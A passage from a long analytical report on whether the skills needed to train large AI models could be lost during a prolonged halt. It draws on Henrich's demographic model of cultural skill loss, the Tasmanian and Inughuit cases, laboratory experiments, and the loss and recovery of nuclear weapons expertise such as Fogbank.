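Suppose archaeologists know ten lost devices from one find each and two devices from two finds each. The formula gives 100 / 4, so at least 25 more devices are missing from the list. But the formula assumes that finds are independent and that every device has some chance of turning up. It leaves out devices that rotted completely, so its estimate is furthest below the true number where the most has rotted away. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek geared calculator for astronomy, is a reason to doubt that the short lists are complete. It is the only machine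 of its complexity to survive from antiquity, and divers found it by chance in a shipwreck. Its makers almost certainly built simpler versions first, but none of those have been found.

Because of this bias, nobody can know whether Kelly is right that no technology has ever gone extinct. The surveys can show only that technologies which left good records have rarely stayed lost. Fortier-Dubois's rule still holds in a weaker form: among the lost technologies we know about, people have usually recovered or replaced the ones they wanted.

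This bias matters less for AI than it first appears, because the losses missing from the catalogues disproportionately involve perishable materials, unwritten crafts, small groups and secret workshops. Deep learning as a whole is at the opposite extreme, with its textbooks, public code and millions of users. Correcting for the bias raises our estimate of how often people have lost unrecorded skills, but not of how often they have lost methods that thousands of institutions had written down. Maas fairly warns against ruling out ancient societies merely because they are ancient, but the relevant difference here is the number of copies and practitioners, and hardly any ancient craft had as many as deep learning has.

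Some parts of AI fall in the vulnerable group, especially the practical skill of keeping a large training run stable. If that skill disappeared with the company that had it, a later team would notice only that its runs failed more often than it expected from the old papers.

The loss of a technology can also go unnoticed while the technology is in plain view, because people often discover that they can no longer make something only when they try. NASA had a full set of drawings for the F-1 engine, and American weapons laboratories believed that they could make Fogbank, a secret warhead material, until they needed more of it. Catalogues classify a technology as dormant if its workings are on record, but no one has checked whether most of these technologies can still be made. Some would be quick to revive and others would take years of new research, so the surveys probably undercount practical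 losses even among recent, well-documented machines. This uncertainty would grow during a halt on AI. Inspectors could count chips and papers, but nobody could measure how much of the skill was left without a large training run, which the halt would forbid.

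## Models and experiments on how populations lose skills

Greek fire and Damascus steel disappeared for reasons specific to each. Some anthropologists think there is also a general cause, which is that skills tend to be lost when too few people practise them. Their cases come from small societies without writing, which are a poor match for deep learning. But they have also expressed the idea as an equation, so we can check each of its assumptions against AI.

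### Useful arts that disappeared

In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers collected cases from the Pacific in which islanders had stopped making canoes, pottery, or bows and arrows. The people of the Torres Islands, in the north of Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy boats, but Rivers found them using bamboo rafts that were useless for fishing and too flimsy to reach other island groups. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands went without canoes for a time, and by the mid-nineteenth century some were relearning to build crude ones. Both places had wood. Rivers noted that in parts of Oceania only a small group of specialists built canoes, so a few deaths could end the craft. Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, revived these cases but conceded that Rivers's evidence is too thin to favour any particular explanation.

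Henrich's main case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and its people apparently met nobody else until Europeans arrived, when the island's population was about 4,000. Europeans recorded about 24 items in the Tasmanian toolkit. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres away across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and barbed fishing spears.

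Archaeologists can date some of the change. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear across the island at around the same time, and European visitors reported that Tasmanians refused offers of fish in disgust. Yet Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period.

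The Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools, and one archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that seal bones still appear in the record after the fish bones stop.

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland lost several tools and later got them back. Their ancestors had hunted from kayaks and large skin boats. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) describes how the group became isolated between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. When a British expedition met them in 1818, they had no kayaks, bows or leisters (pronged fishing spears). Without kayaks they could hunt sea animals only from the ice, so each spring they had to kill enough to last the summer. An American explorer counted 140 people in the whole region in the 1850s.

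In the early 1860s about sixteen migrants from Baffin Island reached the Inughuit, led by Qillarsuaq, who had fled after killing two people. One of the migrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that they had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot reindeer with bows, spear salmon and add long entrance tunnels to their snow houses. The migrants adopted the local sledge because it was better than theirs. According to *Living in an oasis* (Jeppesen, Appelt and colleagues, 2018), Qillarsuaq decided to leave about six years after he arrived. Much of the teaching therefore probably took only a few years.

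In the most common account, an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make these things. That date can't be right if the tools were already missing in 1818. Hastrup and colleagues connect the loss with isolation, and mention epidemics only as a probable cause of a later fall in population. In *The Morris Bay Kayak*, Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2016) studied the remains of a kayak from further north and argue that people in the region used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. The loss may therefore have taken only a few generations. An earlier epidemic could explain such a fast loss, but the kayak doesn't show that one occurred.

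The Inughuit relearned their lost skills quickly because people elsewhere still had them, whereas the Tasmanians had no neighbours to learn from. After a worldwide halt on AI, there would also be no one to learn from, unless some group had gone on training large models illegally.

### Henrich's model

Henrich wanted to explain how one population could lose some skills while improving others. Suppose N people are learning to make fishing nets, and we can score each person's skill with a number. All of them try to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most end up worse than she is, because they misunderstand or miss something. A few end up better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of these.

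Two numbers describe how hard the skill is to copy. The typical shortfall, α, is the gap between the expert's score and the most common score among her learners. The spread, β, measures how much the learners' scores vary. If a technique is hard to copy and everybody gets it wrong in the same way, α is large and β is small.

The model assumes that learners' scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The derivation needs two facts about this curve. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, and the best of N people drawn from it scores, on average, β × ln N above the group's average. (ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time N doubles.)

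Now compare the average skill of one generation with that of the next. By copying the best person instead of an average one, learners start from a level that is β ln N higher. Imperfect copying then costs them α, less the 0.577β by which the average of the curve exceeds its peak. Adding the two gives

change in average skill = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger population does better only because it is more likely to contain somebody exceptional. When the change is zero, the population is just large enough to keep its skill:

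critical N = exp(α/β − 0.577).

The critical population is exp(6.423), or about 616 learners, when α/β is 7, and exp(8.423), or about 4,550, when α/β is 9. Each increase of 1 in this measure of difficulty multiplies the number of learners required by about 2.7.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Critical number of learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
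|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

Henrich estimates N for Tasmania at 800 to 1,000. He starts with the island's 4,000 inhabitants, leaves out children and perhaps the old, and assumes that men and women learned different crafts. N was larger before the sea rose, because Tasmanians could also learn from people in southern Australia. If N fell from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill of difficulty 8 would switch from slow improvement to slow decline, while a skill of difficulty 7 would keep improving, but more slowly. This fits what happened in Tasmania, where bone tools disappeared and stone tools improved.

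The model could also explain why the lost crafts stayed lost over the next few thousand years. Gifted Tasmanians could have reinvented the fishing net many times, but too few people would have copied it well. The skill would have faded again after some generations, perhaps without leaving anything for archaeologists to find.

These results depend little on the Gumbel curve. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, reran the model with an ordinary bell curve and got the same pattern, with a somewhat lower risk of loss. The values of α and β matter far more, because they appear in an exponential, and nobody has measured them for any Tasmanian tool. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), describe the one attempt to estimate them outside the laboratory. The anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women in Tonga who were learning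 an elaborate weaving technique. He found that their skill followed a Gumbel curve and that losses were plausible if the instructors were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and weavers had begun to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

### Tests with groups of volunteers

Field cases can't separate the effect of population size from those of climate, trade or chance, so researchers have tried to reproduce it in the laboratory. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had volunteers play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. At the start the players saw how to make an arrowhead, which was easy and earned little, and a fishing net, which took many exact steps and earned more. In later rounds they could see their group members' scores and choose whom to copy. Small groups often gave up on the net and lost the ability to make it, while larger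 groups more often kept both tools and improved them.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) arranged volunteers in ten successive generations and let each learner see the work of either one or five people from the generation before. When the task was to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software, skill rose over the generations if learners had five people to copy and hardly changed if they had one. In a second task, the researchers trained the first generation to tie a set of climbing knots. Later generations got worse at the knots in both arrangements, but more slowly when they had five people to copy. The knot task is closer to a halt in AI development, because it began with competent people and measured how much of their skill later generations kept.

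In 2010, however, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had found that larger groups did no better than smaller ones at making paper planes, although the planes flew further over successive generations of volunteers. Henrich and colleagues answer that the task was probably too easy for group size to matter. This fits the model, in which an easy skill has a very small critical population. But testing the model requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the result, because otherwise any failed prediction could be explained by calling the task easy.

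In a later experiment with paper planes, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues found that volunteers who worked alone improved about as much as those who could study one earlier plane (*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, 2019). People can therefore master paper planes by trial and error, as Henrich and colleagues had supposed. But learners who could study two or four planes did not improve at all, although the planes included better designs. Keeping several planes in mind seems to have overloaded their memory, which the model does not account for. J. P. Martens, a critic, proposed that larger groups would do better if learners also had cues such as each maker's prestige. In *Reply to Martens* (2019), Fay and colleagues called this plausible but said it needs more evidence.

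The effect therefore seems real for difficult skills when learners can tell whom to copy. But the laboratory groups were tiny. In the model, only the ratio of population sizes matters, so a fall from 16 people to 4 has the same effect as one from 4,000 to 1,000. No experiment has tested whether this is true.

### The dispute over population size

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that Tasmanian technology may have been adequate for Tasmanian needs. In his comparisons of hunter-gatherers, toolkit complexity depended on how risky the environment was and how often people moved camp, rather than on population size. On this view, the Tasmanians gave up some tools because those tools were no longer worth the trouble.

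Henrich had tried to rule out climate as the explanation by looking at people in similar conditions. Tierra del Fuego lies ten degrees further south than southern Tasmania and has a similar cold, windy coast, and its people also lived on seals, shellfish and birds. They had bows, barbed spears, seal nets, bird snares, sewn canoes and layered skin clothing. There were also at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. This is good reason to doubt that the climate made such tools pointless, but one comparison can't establish that population made the difference.

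In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made the most thorough case against the model. They first challenged its assumption that everybody copies the most skilled person, arguing that children in most small societies learn mainly from their parents. Simulations show no link between population size and skill if learners copy only a parent, or whatever most people do.

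Henrich and colleagues replied that field studies from Fiji to Siberia show people learning first from their parents and later from somebody more skilled, especially where skill varies a lot. They also pointed to a result in the original article. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole equation is multiplied by p:

change in average skill = p × [−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

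Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same for any p above zero.

That result holds only because the calculation assumes that children, on average, lose no skill when they learn from their parents. If they lose as much when copying a parent as when copying an expert, the critical population becomes exp((α/β − 0.577)/p). For a skill with α/β = 7 and p = 0.5, the critical population rises from 616 to about 380,000. No small society could then keep such a skill, so either parents pass on skills much more faithfully than the model's experts do, or real crafts are easier to copy than these values of α/β imply.

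The objection matters less for AI than for hunter-gatherers. Developers publish test scores, and engineers can usually see whose model performs best, even if they can't see how its makers trained it.

Vaesen and colleagues also object that the skill the Tasmanians lost was an easy one. The only tools they are known to have stopped making are bone points, which can be made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. They went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and shell necklaces, all of which are harder. Under the model, a shrinking population should lose its hardest skills first, so this is a serious problem for the Tasmanian case, which inspired the model. Henrich and colleagues left a full answer to a separate paper and argued that the theory depends little on any single example. They did suggest that bone tools belonged to a larger package, and some of the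 points were probably used to sew warm clothing, which is a harder skill. Even so, Tasmania is now weak support for the theory.

The two sides also disagree about what happens as skill declines. In an example from Vaesen and colleagues, an epidemic leaves a group catching 90 fish a day with its nets instead of 100. The group could accept the smaller catch, since it has fewer people to feed, or practise more, but it has no reason to abandon nets. Henrich and colleagues reply with the example of a bow. If people forget how to make a good bowstring, their bow doesn't shoot at all, rather than working 10 per cent less well, and then nobody has a reason to learn how to shape arrows.

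AI training can fail partially or completely. A poor mixture of training data produces a somewhat weaker model, but the model is still useful, and its developers can see that something is wrong. An error in how thousands of chips exchange their results can stop a run completely, and a team that can't fix it gets no practice with the later parts of the run.

Statistical comparisons of real societies favour the critics, at least by number of studies. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside some other factor. Only two supported a link between population size and complexity, one covering ten island groups in Oceania and the other covering farmers and herders. Collard, a co-author of the critique, also led the second study. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that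 among 40 societies of farmers and herders, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Four of the six studies that did not support the link tied complexity only to environmental risk.

Henrich and colleagues respond that several of the negative studies reuse largely the same data, and that a census doesn't measure N, the number of people who learn from one another. A band of 50 that trades and marries with its neighbours may share skills with thousands. This is correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since hardly anyone has measured N this way. The positive results also have a weakness, because larger societies have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith can master harder techniques because he practises all day, whatever the size of the population.

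The mechanism is believable and works in the laboratory, but no one has shown that it caused any particular loss in history.

### What N would be for AI

N for AI depends on which skill one counts. At a cautious guess, hundreds of thousands of people can train a small neural network. Even if that skill's difficulty were 9, the number could fall from 500,000 to 5,000 and still exceed the critical population. Its real difficulty is surely much lower, since beginners learn it from free courses and find out within minutes whether their program works. A halt that allowed small models would not endanger this skill.

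Perhaps a few thousand people have worked on the largest training runs. With 3,000 learners, the equation predicts a decline for any skill with a difficulty above about 8.6. Frontier developers have kept improving, so if the model applies to them at all, their skill must be easier than that. N may be only in the hundreds, the number of learners in each company, because companies keep their recipes from one another. Those learners also divide the work, so that some know the data and others the chips. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (2023), a modelling paper, suggests that dividing into specialised guilds can increase a population's total knowledge while making each guild's knowledge easier to lose; the knowledge of Rivers's canoe builders was vulnerable in the same way.

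A large field can also behave like a small one when many of its members learn from the same source. According to *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022), the effective number of learners can fall well below the headcount when many people learn from one teacher. If ten thousand engineers all copy the same published recipe, they have few alternatives when it fails.

The model doesn't cover a strict halt. In Tasmania fewer people made each tool, but learners could still watch somebody make one. During a halt, newcomers would have no large training run to watch or practise on. No value of N represents this situation, and α would rise sharply even if thousands of former experts were still alive.

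The timescales are also very different. In the model, skills are lost when one generation copies another, and the bone tools of Rocky Cape took some 3,500 years, or about 140 generations, to disappear. A twenty-year halt is shorter than one working life, so many of the original engineers would still be available at the end of it, though rusty. The model doesn't cover how much a person forgets, and it gives little reason to expect a short halt to erase AI skills through a shrinking population. After sixty years, however, almost nobody who had done the work would be left.

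Writing weakens a central assumption of Henrich's model, that learners can copy only the living. Under that assumption, an expert's discovery is lost if nobody learns it before she dies. But a reader can go back to the best work of any earlier generation, however badly the people in between understood it. Writing therefore protects explicit knowledge, but not tacit knowledge.

When computers copy code exactly, α and β are both zero, so the change in the equation is zero whether N is one or a million. Copying errors return when a new group has to alter the program for different hardware, because people then need to understand it.

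Trained models are harder to place in the equation, but a capable one might count as a teacher, since it can pass on explicit knowledge and doesn't retire. A million copies of it would not count as a million learners, because they share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, and a larger N helps only because people's results vary. One working copy could be enough to preserve a skill. How much it could teach about large training runs would depend on how much its developers had used such models to run them before the halt.

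## Interviews and records from nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons design is a modern skill whose practitioners keep extensive records, so it is a closer comparison for AI than canoes or bone tools. Only small groups have ever practised it. The United States has twice stopped the test explosions its designers relied on, in 1958 and 1992, and has had to remake a weapon material after closing the plant that produced it.

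MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used this history to challenge the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They accepted that the explicit knowledge could not be withdrawn, because too much of it was already public. But if designers also need tacit knowledge, that knowledge survives only while they train successors. After a long enough gap, perhaps two generations, people would have to relearn the skill by trial and error. Renewed development would then have "some of the characteristics of reinvention rather than simply copying".

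MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) checked the idea that nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, and so could be lost, against the wartime work at Los Alamos, the accounts of weapons designers and the history of later programmes. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the article with a list of their interviewees.

### From known physics to a working bomb

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, the physicist Robert Serber gave its recruits five lectures on what was already known. The idea of the bomb was essentially complete. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the rest would be easy once factories had supplied the nuclear material. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43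 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000.

Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much came from practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. Plutonium from the new reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied, so in July 1944 they had to abandon the design they had planned for it. Theorists struggled with an unfamiliar branch of physics until a British specialist, Geoffrey Taylor, gave them an intuitive grasp of it. The laboratory hired an entomologist because biologists were good at handling very small samples.

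So the known physics was not enough to build a bomb, but the missing knowledge was not necessarily tacit. Once plutonium's properties have been measured, anyone can look them up, and much of the rest may have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this, and add that historians had not studied the wartime project with the distinction between tacit and written knowledge in mind.

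### What the designers said

The interviews address tacit knowledge more directly. Between 1989 and 1991 the two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and its rival, Livermore in California. Some designed weapons and others ran the computers. The sociologists had no security clearance and asked only about how people did the work, not about particular weapons.

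By then the designers had programs of up to a million lines that simulated an explosion, but the interviewees did not think these had replaced personal skill. By one estimate, the programs captured 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it. Even a full test was hard to interpret, because the explosion destroyed nearby instruments and several explanations could fit the overall result. A program could therefore predict the result for one weapon correctly for the wrong reasons and then fail on the next.

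The designers filled this gap with what they called judgement, a sense of which parts of a calculation to trust. A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Newcomers worked beside senior colleagues, who reviewed every proposal. One designer tried to put the whole skill into a classified textbook but gave up, saying it was "too dynamic".

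Estimates of the number of experienced American designers in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70, compared with a peak of about 80 in 1976. With 50 learners, Henrich's equation predicts that any skill with a difficulty above about 4.5 will decline. Yet the designers kept improving their methods while testing continued. One likely reason is that tests exposed mistakes that apprentices would otherwise have copied, a kind of correction that Henrich's model does not include.

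Production also relied on judgement. Written specifications never covered everything that mattered, and production workers learned to fill in the rest. When a part had a small nick or scratch, plant staff asked the designers whether it would matter. Livermore was handling 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system.

Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to claim that only testing could preserve weapons skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi have a good reply to this charge of bias. The minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had reason to praise their own programs. But most of the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, and cruder designs tolerate more error. The interviews are therefore better evidence about the skill needed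 to build the best weapons than about the skill needed to build any weapon at all. The same caution applies to AI, because a group starting again could begin with a model much less capable than the old frontier models.

### What later programmes had to redo

The Soviet bomb programme suggests that having a detailed description of a weapon does not make it easy to build. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy, gave the Soviet Union such a description of the first American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, decided to copy that bomb because it was known to work. When he asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later wrote that Fuchs's information hardly reduced the experimental work, because his colleagues had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

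Britain had documents and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and who afterwards compiled a manual from memory. They knew what the finished bomb should be like but often not how to make its parts. The first plans for a British atomic research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, assumed fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The team had meant to duplicate the American bomb but changed the design during development, at first for safety reasons.

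Access to another laboratory's files did not guarantee success either. Livermore, founded in 1952, could read Los Alamos's records, but relations between the two were poor. Livermore's first three tests were failures or disappointments, partly because it had deliberately tried something new. The first test left the tower that had held the device standing.

| Programme | Start to first test | Information from an earlier programme |
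|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A detailed description, from a spy |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | Los Alamos veterans and a manual written from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | No known design information |
| China | about 1955–1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but little about design |

Two later cases support the same conclusion. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven design, yet Pakistan took several years to master it. One compared the design to a cookbook, which doesn't guarantee a good cake at the first attempt. Iraq bought modern equipment and relevant software from abroad, but after about fifteen years it still had no weapon when war interrupted its programme in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise its shortage of skilled people. Israeli bombing had also destroyed a reactor in 1981, and Iraq had trouble producing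 the nuclear material, so its failure had several causes.

The dates in the table don't show how long it takes to relearn weapons design, because every country also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material. But they count against the strongest version of the tacit knowledge argument. Britain had the most personal contact with an earlier programme, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only written documents. Resources seem to have mattered more than contact with people who had already done the work. Stalin gave his project enormous priority, while the British one had to compete with other departments for skilled staff.

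The new countries' first tests also all seem to have succeeded. The two sociologists acknowledge that this is a problem for the view that the skill can pass only from person to person. Able people with enough money evidently re-created it without a teacher in four to nine years, while also building a new industry. Tacit knowledge also seems to have mattered less in the next step, from atomic to hydrogen bombs. Three of the four countries that followed the United States made that step faster than it had.

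### Uninvention with qualifications

MacKenzie and Spinardi attached three qualifications to their conclusion. First, later builders would know that the weapon is possible, which would encourage them and help them decide where to concentrate. The Soviet Union had only a modest research effort until the American bombs of 1945, and Britain's test in 1952 persuaded French officials that a country smaller than a superpower could succeed. Second, related skills would survive in civilian nuclear power and conventional military engineering. Third, a group that wanted only a crude weapon might need less skill than any known programme had used, though nobody has demonstrated this.

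They therefore compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction that would slow rearmament, perhaps enough for inspectors to notice in time, but not prevent it. They thought lasting uninvention would also require control of nuclear materials and a change in what states wanted.

The first qualification applies unevenly to AI. After a halt, developers would know that large language models work because people around the world had used them, and this would shorten the rebuild time R. But if the halt began before anyone had built AGI, there would be no equivalent of Hiroshima to prove that AGI was possible. The remaining work, D, would still involve the doubts and dead ends of a first invention.

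### What happened when testing stopped

A country can lose design skill without meaning to disarm. Older interviewees recalled that during the American testing moratorium, which began in 1958 and lasted about three years, some senior staff left and younger staff came to trust the computer programs more. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected certain weapons, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile. Three years without tests had been enough to make people overconfident, though the ageing problem might have surprised them even without a moratorium.

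The United States stopped testing again in 1992. The next year, Los Alamos gathered 22 current and retired staff to discuss its future. Some feared that many people would be willing to approve new or altered weapons with little or no data. One speaker suggested that the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons if it could not test them, and the published record contains no objection.

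Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has criticised the uninvention argument and proposed a transactional view of tacit knowledge. On a view of this kind, whether knowledge is tacit depends on how people deal with each other, and is not simply a fixed stock that experts carry and that is lost when they retire. Two designers who have shared an office for years can leave almost everything unsaid, but they have to explain themselves to a newcomer or an auditor. Ending nuclear testing could therefore make some knowledge more explicit, because it creates people who need explanations. But somebody must know what to ask while the person who can answer is still there.

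The period after 1992 supports both sides to some extent. Congress required a programme to maintain the weapons without nuclear tests, and the laboratories turned to simulation, smaller experiments and the refurbishment of old warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, says that in 2000 the models at Los Alamos could not show whether a substitute for one warhead material would behave like the original. By 2007 the models had improved enough to give much greater confidence. Designers had gained explicit knowledge while they could not carry out a full test.

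In another case, managers refurbishing the B61 bomb relied too much on simulation. They assumed that computer analysis would yield a sound design and that a physical test would only confirm it, so they left no time in the schedule for a failure. Some tests failed and outside reviewers recommended a delay, but production went ahead.

The laboratories also tried to save their records. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2020) describes a classified library with six digitising labs and holdings that go back to the first years of the nuclear programme. Coggeshall's *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (2020) describes hundreds of boxes, including laboratory notebooks and welding procedures, from Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores in American weapons until 1989. Even so, Los Alamos took over the work and did not deliver its first core for the stockpile until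 2007. Low demand and the difficulty of equipping a plutonium plant explain part of that gap, so it is not a measure of lost skill.

Nobody knows how much of the old judgement survives, because only nuclear tests could fully check it, and those have stopped. A designer who completed ten years of training in 1992, at the age of 35, would be 69 in 2026. The post-1992 record is also a poor guide to the effects of neglect, because the refurbishment programme alone cost about $2.1 billion between 2003 and 2008 and kept many people working on real weapons. That record resembles a halt in which AI laboratories keep their staff and go on running small models, so it is much weaker evidence about a halt that disbands the laboratories.

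### Fogbank

Fogbank is a material in some American warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarines. Its composition and purpose are classified, but official accounts of the attempt to make it again are unusually detailed.

A plant at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. In the early 1990s, when no current warhead needed more, officials decided to end production and dismantle the plant. They had not yet planned to refurbish the W76. When that programme began in 2000, only a small pilot plant was left. According to GAO, the makers had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

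The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons plants, knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the biggest risks in the programme. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and consider an easier substitute. It carried out each part of the plan late or incompletely. The new plant, the first manufacturing facility built at Y-12 in thirty years, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules and delays in training staff and calibrating instruments. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when managers moved its money to other programmes. They paid for more experiments there in 2004, which showed that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but the plant still did less work than planned. They shelved the substitute in 2000 because they were confident they could make Fogbank again and because the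 Navy wanted the material that had been through nuclear tests.

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority across the laboratories and plants, but the first warhead was still finished a year late, in September 2008.

"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 account in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, traces the problem to an impurity. The new plant purified its starting material better than the old one had, which removed a chemical that the process needed. The original makers had set a maximum for the resulting impurity but no minimum, because they did not know that the product depended on it. Once investigators understood this, workers could add the chemical deliberately and control the result.

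The retired workers had never known the crucial fact, so interviewing every one of them before retirement might not have revealed it. The old process had worked partly by luck, as had a Damascus smith's choice of ore, and a cleaner supply exposed the gap in their knowledge. The loss is commonly attributed to workers taking their secrets into retirement, and their absence certainly made the restart harder. The people who recovered the process came to understand it better than its original makers had.

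Officials disagreed about whether to call this forgetting. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints NNSA's answer to GAO. NNSA denied losing the recipe and attributed the trouble to the normal difficulty of starting a complex process, made worse by retirements. It also described the new material as at least as good as the old. NNSA may have been right that it still had the recipe, but the recipe was incomplete, and nobody could have discovered that by reading it.

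The cost overrun was $69 million, of which only $22 million went on solving the production problems. Another $23 million went on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant in Texas ready while it waited. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* puts the cost of the new plant at about a further $50 million. The overrun was about 2.4 per cent of the $2.9 billion that NNSA estimated in 2008 for the whole W76 programme.

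The rebuild time depends on the starting date. Successful production came in spring 2008, about eight years after the decision of 2000, but much of that time went to planning, building or waiting for money. Measured from the opening of the new plant, the rebuild took roughly two years, which is what NNSA had originally allowed for relearning the process. GAO noticed that the delay in opening the plant matched the programme's delay almost exactly. On that evidence, poor management explains more of the delay than lost knowledge does.

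Some officials cited the episode as a reason to design new warheads that would be easier to make. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argued instead that recovery had needed only some emphasis and that the existing programmes were good enough. Fogbank production still depended on a single site after the recovery. *Purification Facility Remains Shutdown After Chemical Spill* (Jacobson, 2015) reported that an accident in December 2014 had closed the building that produces the material, with no date for reopening.

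### Disarmament as unmaking a system

A weapons programme needs more than skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis also lists nuclear material, computing power, money and institutions able to manage a large construction project. A state that lacks any of these can't make use of its experts.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) bases a theory of disarmament on the idea that a weapons complex is a system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions that sustain one another. Meanings here are people's beliefs about what the weapons are for and whether they are legitimate. The system lasts only if people keep funding it, recruiting for it, writing its manuals and keeping politicians interested. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the links between these elements break, and Ritchie uses the American complex after the Cold War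 to illustrate how that could happen.

Ritchie therefore places disarmament on a spectrum. At the weak end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps the parts, factories and staff. Further along, it gives up all means of production. Further still, it accepts limits on civilian nuclear power, because a country with reactors can rearm more easily. He doesn't claim that disarmament must go that far, and notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

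No point on the spectrum guarantees that a state will not rearm. Ritchie expects that a state determined to do so, whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed. He calls complete irreversibility a "regulative ideal", Kant's term for a goal that people can approach but never reach. He also separates a state's capacity to rearm from its intention. *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, takes the point about intention further and argues that people can abandon a useless technology without forgetting it. That works if they come to see the technology as useless, which would be hard with AGI because many people expect enormous benefits from it.

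The theory has had little testing. The closest case is South Africa, which gave up a small arsenal, and no established nuclear-armed state has disarmed. Still, the spectrum is easy to apply to AI. The weakest halt would forbid large training runs but leave the chips, code and teams in place, so R would grow only slowly. A stronger one would break up the teams and dismantle the largest computing clusters. The strongest would restrict chip factories, and would meet the same objection as limits on nuclear power, because the rest of the economy uses chips too.

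### Which of these conditions AI shares

Four conditions made loss more likely in the nuclear cases. Few people had the skill, secrecy stopped others from learning it, one customer could end the work by not ordering any more, and full tests were too costly or politically difficult to run often. AI meets them only in part:

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI before a halt | AI during a long halt |
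|---|---|---|---|
| Few practitioners | At most about 80 experienced American designers | Perhaps a few thousand for the largest runs, far more for small models | The first group shrinks; the second need not |
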